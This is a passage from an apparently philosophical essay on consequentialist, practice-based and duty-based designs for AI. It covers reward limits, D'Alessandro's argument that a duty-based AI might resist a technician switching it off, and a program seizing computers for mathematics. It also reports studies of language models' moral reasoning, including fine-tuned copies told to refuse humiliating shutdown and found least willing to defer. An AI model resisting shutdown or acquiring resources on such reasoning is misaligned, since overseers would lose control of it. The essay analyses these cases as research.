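The program may then have to store a record of everything that has happened. So these proofs show that scoring events one at a time can leave out what matters about a sequence of them, as Moore's principle of organic unities would lead us to expect. They do not rule out ranking outcomes as a way to think about morality.

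Some moral requirements conflict with the first four conditions, and adding memory does not resolve the conflict. Suppose a hospital must treat as many patients as it can while keeping the expected number of privacy breaches to one at most. Plan A treats ten patients with no breaches, and plan B treats 20 with two, so the hospital must choose A. Now suppose that each plan has an even chance of being cancelled, in which case nothing happens. A then treats five patients on average with no breaches, while B treats ten with an average of one breach, so B is now permitted and better. Adding the same chance of cancellation to both plans reverses the preference, which violates the third condition. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that rewards cannot always express a goal with a limit attached.

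An absolute prohibition breaks the fourth condition. If the hospital must never risk a breach, no risk is small enough to accept in order to treat another patient. Designers can only approximate the prohibition with a large penalty. If the penalty for a breach equals the value of 1,000 treatments, the program will accept a one in 2,000 chance of a breach to treat one more patient. Many people would think the program was right, since a hospital that refused every such risk could not keep records at all. Those people are rejecting the absolute prohibition. They should do so because of what they think about privacy, not because a penalty is easier to program.

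The first condition is also open to doubt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single number cannot represent goals that we cannot compare or cannot measure on one scale. It recommends staying open to other ways of describing what an agent is for.

### Practices instead of goals

In The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* (2026), Peli Grietzer argues that rational people do not direct their actions at final goals, and that rational AI systems should not either. On this view, people fit their actions to practices such as mathematics and friendship, each of which has its own skills, resources and standards for judging actions. A mathematician, for example, tries to do mathematics well. Her work is part of the practice as a note is part of a melody, and it tends to lead to more good mathematics. De Burgh said something similar about the scenes of a play, and Paton's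 account of Helen's life as a cellist has the same structure.

Causes still matter on this view. Grietzer cites the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that mathematics that is good in one way often leads to mathematics that is good in others. Grietzer infers that a deep theory and the elegant proofs it helps people find belong to a whole that is worth caring about for its own sake. A consequentialist might instead infer that the theory is valuable only because it helps people find the proofs. Both accept the same causal claim, so they must disagree about what has intrinsic value for some other reason.

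Grietzer sums up the idea as "promote x x-ingly". A program that maximised honesty in the world might tell one lie to prevent five, but a program that promoted honesty honestly would refuse, without anyone having to work out how much worse its own lies are than other people's. Grietzer also suggests that a program devoted to mathematics in this way would probably not seize the planet's computers, because seizing them is not part of doing mathematics, but accepts that the boundaries are delicate.

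This depends on whether such practices are natural for machines as well as for people. Grietzer admits to having no strict definition of "natural", but uses it to mean, among other things, stable, easy to learn, and likely to emerge in both human cultures and neural networks. Human mathematicians learn what counts as doing mathematics from colleagues who would shun a thief, and they have families, bodies and other things to do. A program that learns by earning rewards for proofs has none of these. It might come to treat getting more computers as part of doing mathematics well. Its proofs would look the same until it had an opportunity to take computers, so its designers, like the shopkeeper's customers, could not tell the difference from its results.

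The formula also fits some practices that nobody should want. In a feud, each act of revenge, carried out vengefully, leads to more revenge. This does not refute Grietzer, who does not claim that good work leading to more good work completely defines good mathematics. But we need something besides the causal pattern to judge that mathematics is worth continuing and the feud is not.

### Duties and safety

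Designers could instead give a program duties, but the philosopher William D'Alessandro has argued that a duty-based AI need not be safe. Suppose a program has promised a patient that it will stay available all night, and it must keep its promises whatever the consequences. It then has a moral reason to resist a technician who wants to switch it off. Or suppose a program must never cause harm but has no duty to prevent it. It could let another program poison the water supply without breaking its own rules.

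The designers could add a duty to prevent disasters, but then the program has to predict effects and decide which of them are disasters, so the design again depends largely on outcomes. They could add a duty to obey the technician, but then safety depends on the technician. A correct theory of duty might establish whether an act is right without helping much with the separate question of whether a machine is under control.

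### How language models reason about dilemmas

Two studies have looked for consequentialist and duty-based thinking in language models, the programs behind chatbots. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) wrote 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must hit one of two groups. They varied the size of the groups and the people's age, sex, fitness and social position. The models included versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama and Qwen available by early 2025. Most models answered each dilemma five times. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted their reasons into 16 types, eight labelled consequentialist and eight deontological (based on duty).

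Samway and colleagues scored the models' reasons by subtracting the share that were deontological from the share that were consequentialist, so 1 means entirely consequentialist and −1 entirely deontological. The average was 0.05 when the models gave their reasons before deciding and 0.23 when they decided first and explained afterwards. The researchers describe the models as favouring deontological reasons before they decide, but 0.05 is very slightly on the consequentialist side. Models that reasoned first were more likely to save the larger group. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, they scored 0.79, compared with 0.64 for models that decided first.

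All the models gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size. This is unsurprising, because "it saves more lives" is no reason to choose one person over another. Models trained to reason at length were usually more consequentialist than similar models without that training. For example, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.08, while a version with the extra training scored 0.26.

The labels do not match the philosophical dispute very well. Saving someone because of her past contributions counts as consequentialist, although Ross treated gratitude as a separate duty. Saving the vulnerable counts as deontological, although a consequentialist may give extra weight to people who are worse off. Samway and colleagues also warn that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its choice. The study is evidence about how these models answer and explain their answers, but it doesn't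 show whether the larger group ought to be saved.

### Training a model on an ethical theory

In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed a model's apparent values. They first trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, to be helpful whether or not a request was harmful. They then wrote four "constitutions" of ten articles each. Three drew respectively on consequentialism, Kantian ethics and Aristotle's account of virtue. The fourth, the subordinate constitution, drew on Aristotle's account of the natural slave and described an assistant that lets humans set all its goals.

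For each constitution, Del Pinal and colleagues had a larger model criticise and rewrite answers to harmful requests using that constitution. They then trained a copy of the small model on 500 of the rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. In a second version, all the harmful requests in training were about harassment. They tested every copy on 240 harmful requests of many kinds and 360 statements of moral belief, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the replies. The table gives percentages, and the last two columns are for copies whose training covered many kinds of harm.

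| Constitution | Harmful replies after varied training | Harmful replies after training on harassment only | Agreement with utilitarian views | Agreement with deontological views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 92.1 | n/a | 61 | 63 |
| Consequentialist | 7.8 | 18.5 | 82 | 13 |
| Deontological | 6.3 | 22.8 | 16 | 63 |
| Virtuous | 4.4 | 22.0 | 59 | 69 |
| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 25 | 30 |

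Training on a single kind of harm, harassment, made the model much safer in general, but it changed which constitution worked best. The consequentialist copy now did best, instead of the virtuous copy, which did best after varied training. Obedience offered the least protection in both cases. Training also affected opinions it did not directly teach. Learning to refuse harmful requests for consequentialist reasons made a copy much more likely to agree with utilitarian statements about ethics in general. The deontological copy agreed with deontological statements no more often than the starting model, and differed mainly in rejecting utilitarian ones.

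These results come from one small model and cover only what it said, not how it would act if it had power over anything. A low rate of harmful replies is only one kind of safety. The virtuous copy gave the fewest harmful replies after varied training, but its constitution included an instruction to refuse a shutdown meant to humiliate it, and Del Pinal and colleagues found that the virtuous copies were the least willing to defer to authority.

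The harm rates cannot help us choose between the theories, because all four constitutions recommend refusing such requests. All the copies began with the same causal knowledge, and their training was not designed to add to it. Yet afterwards the consequentialist and deontological copies gave opposite answers about whether one may break a rule to get a better result. We should expect this if a system's values can change while its causal knowledge stays the same, as the practical reduction assumes. A defender of the full reduction can reply that at least one of the copies has simply learned to say something false. Training a model to say that aspirin causes headaches would not show that medicine is not about causes, and the same reasoning applies here.
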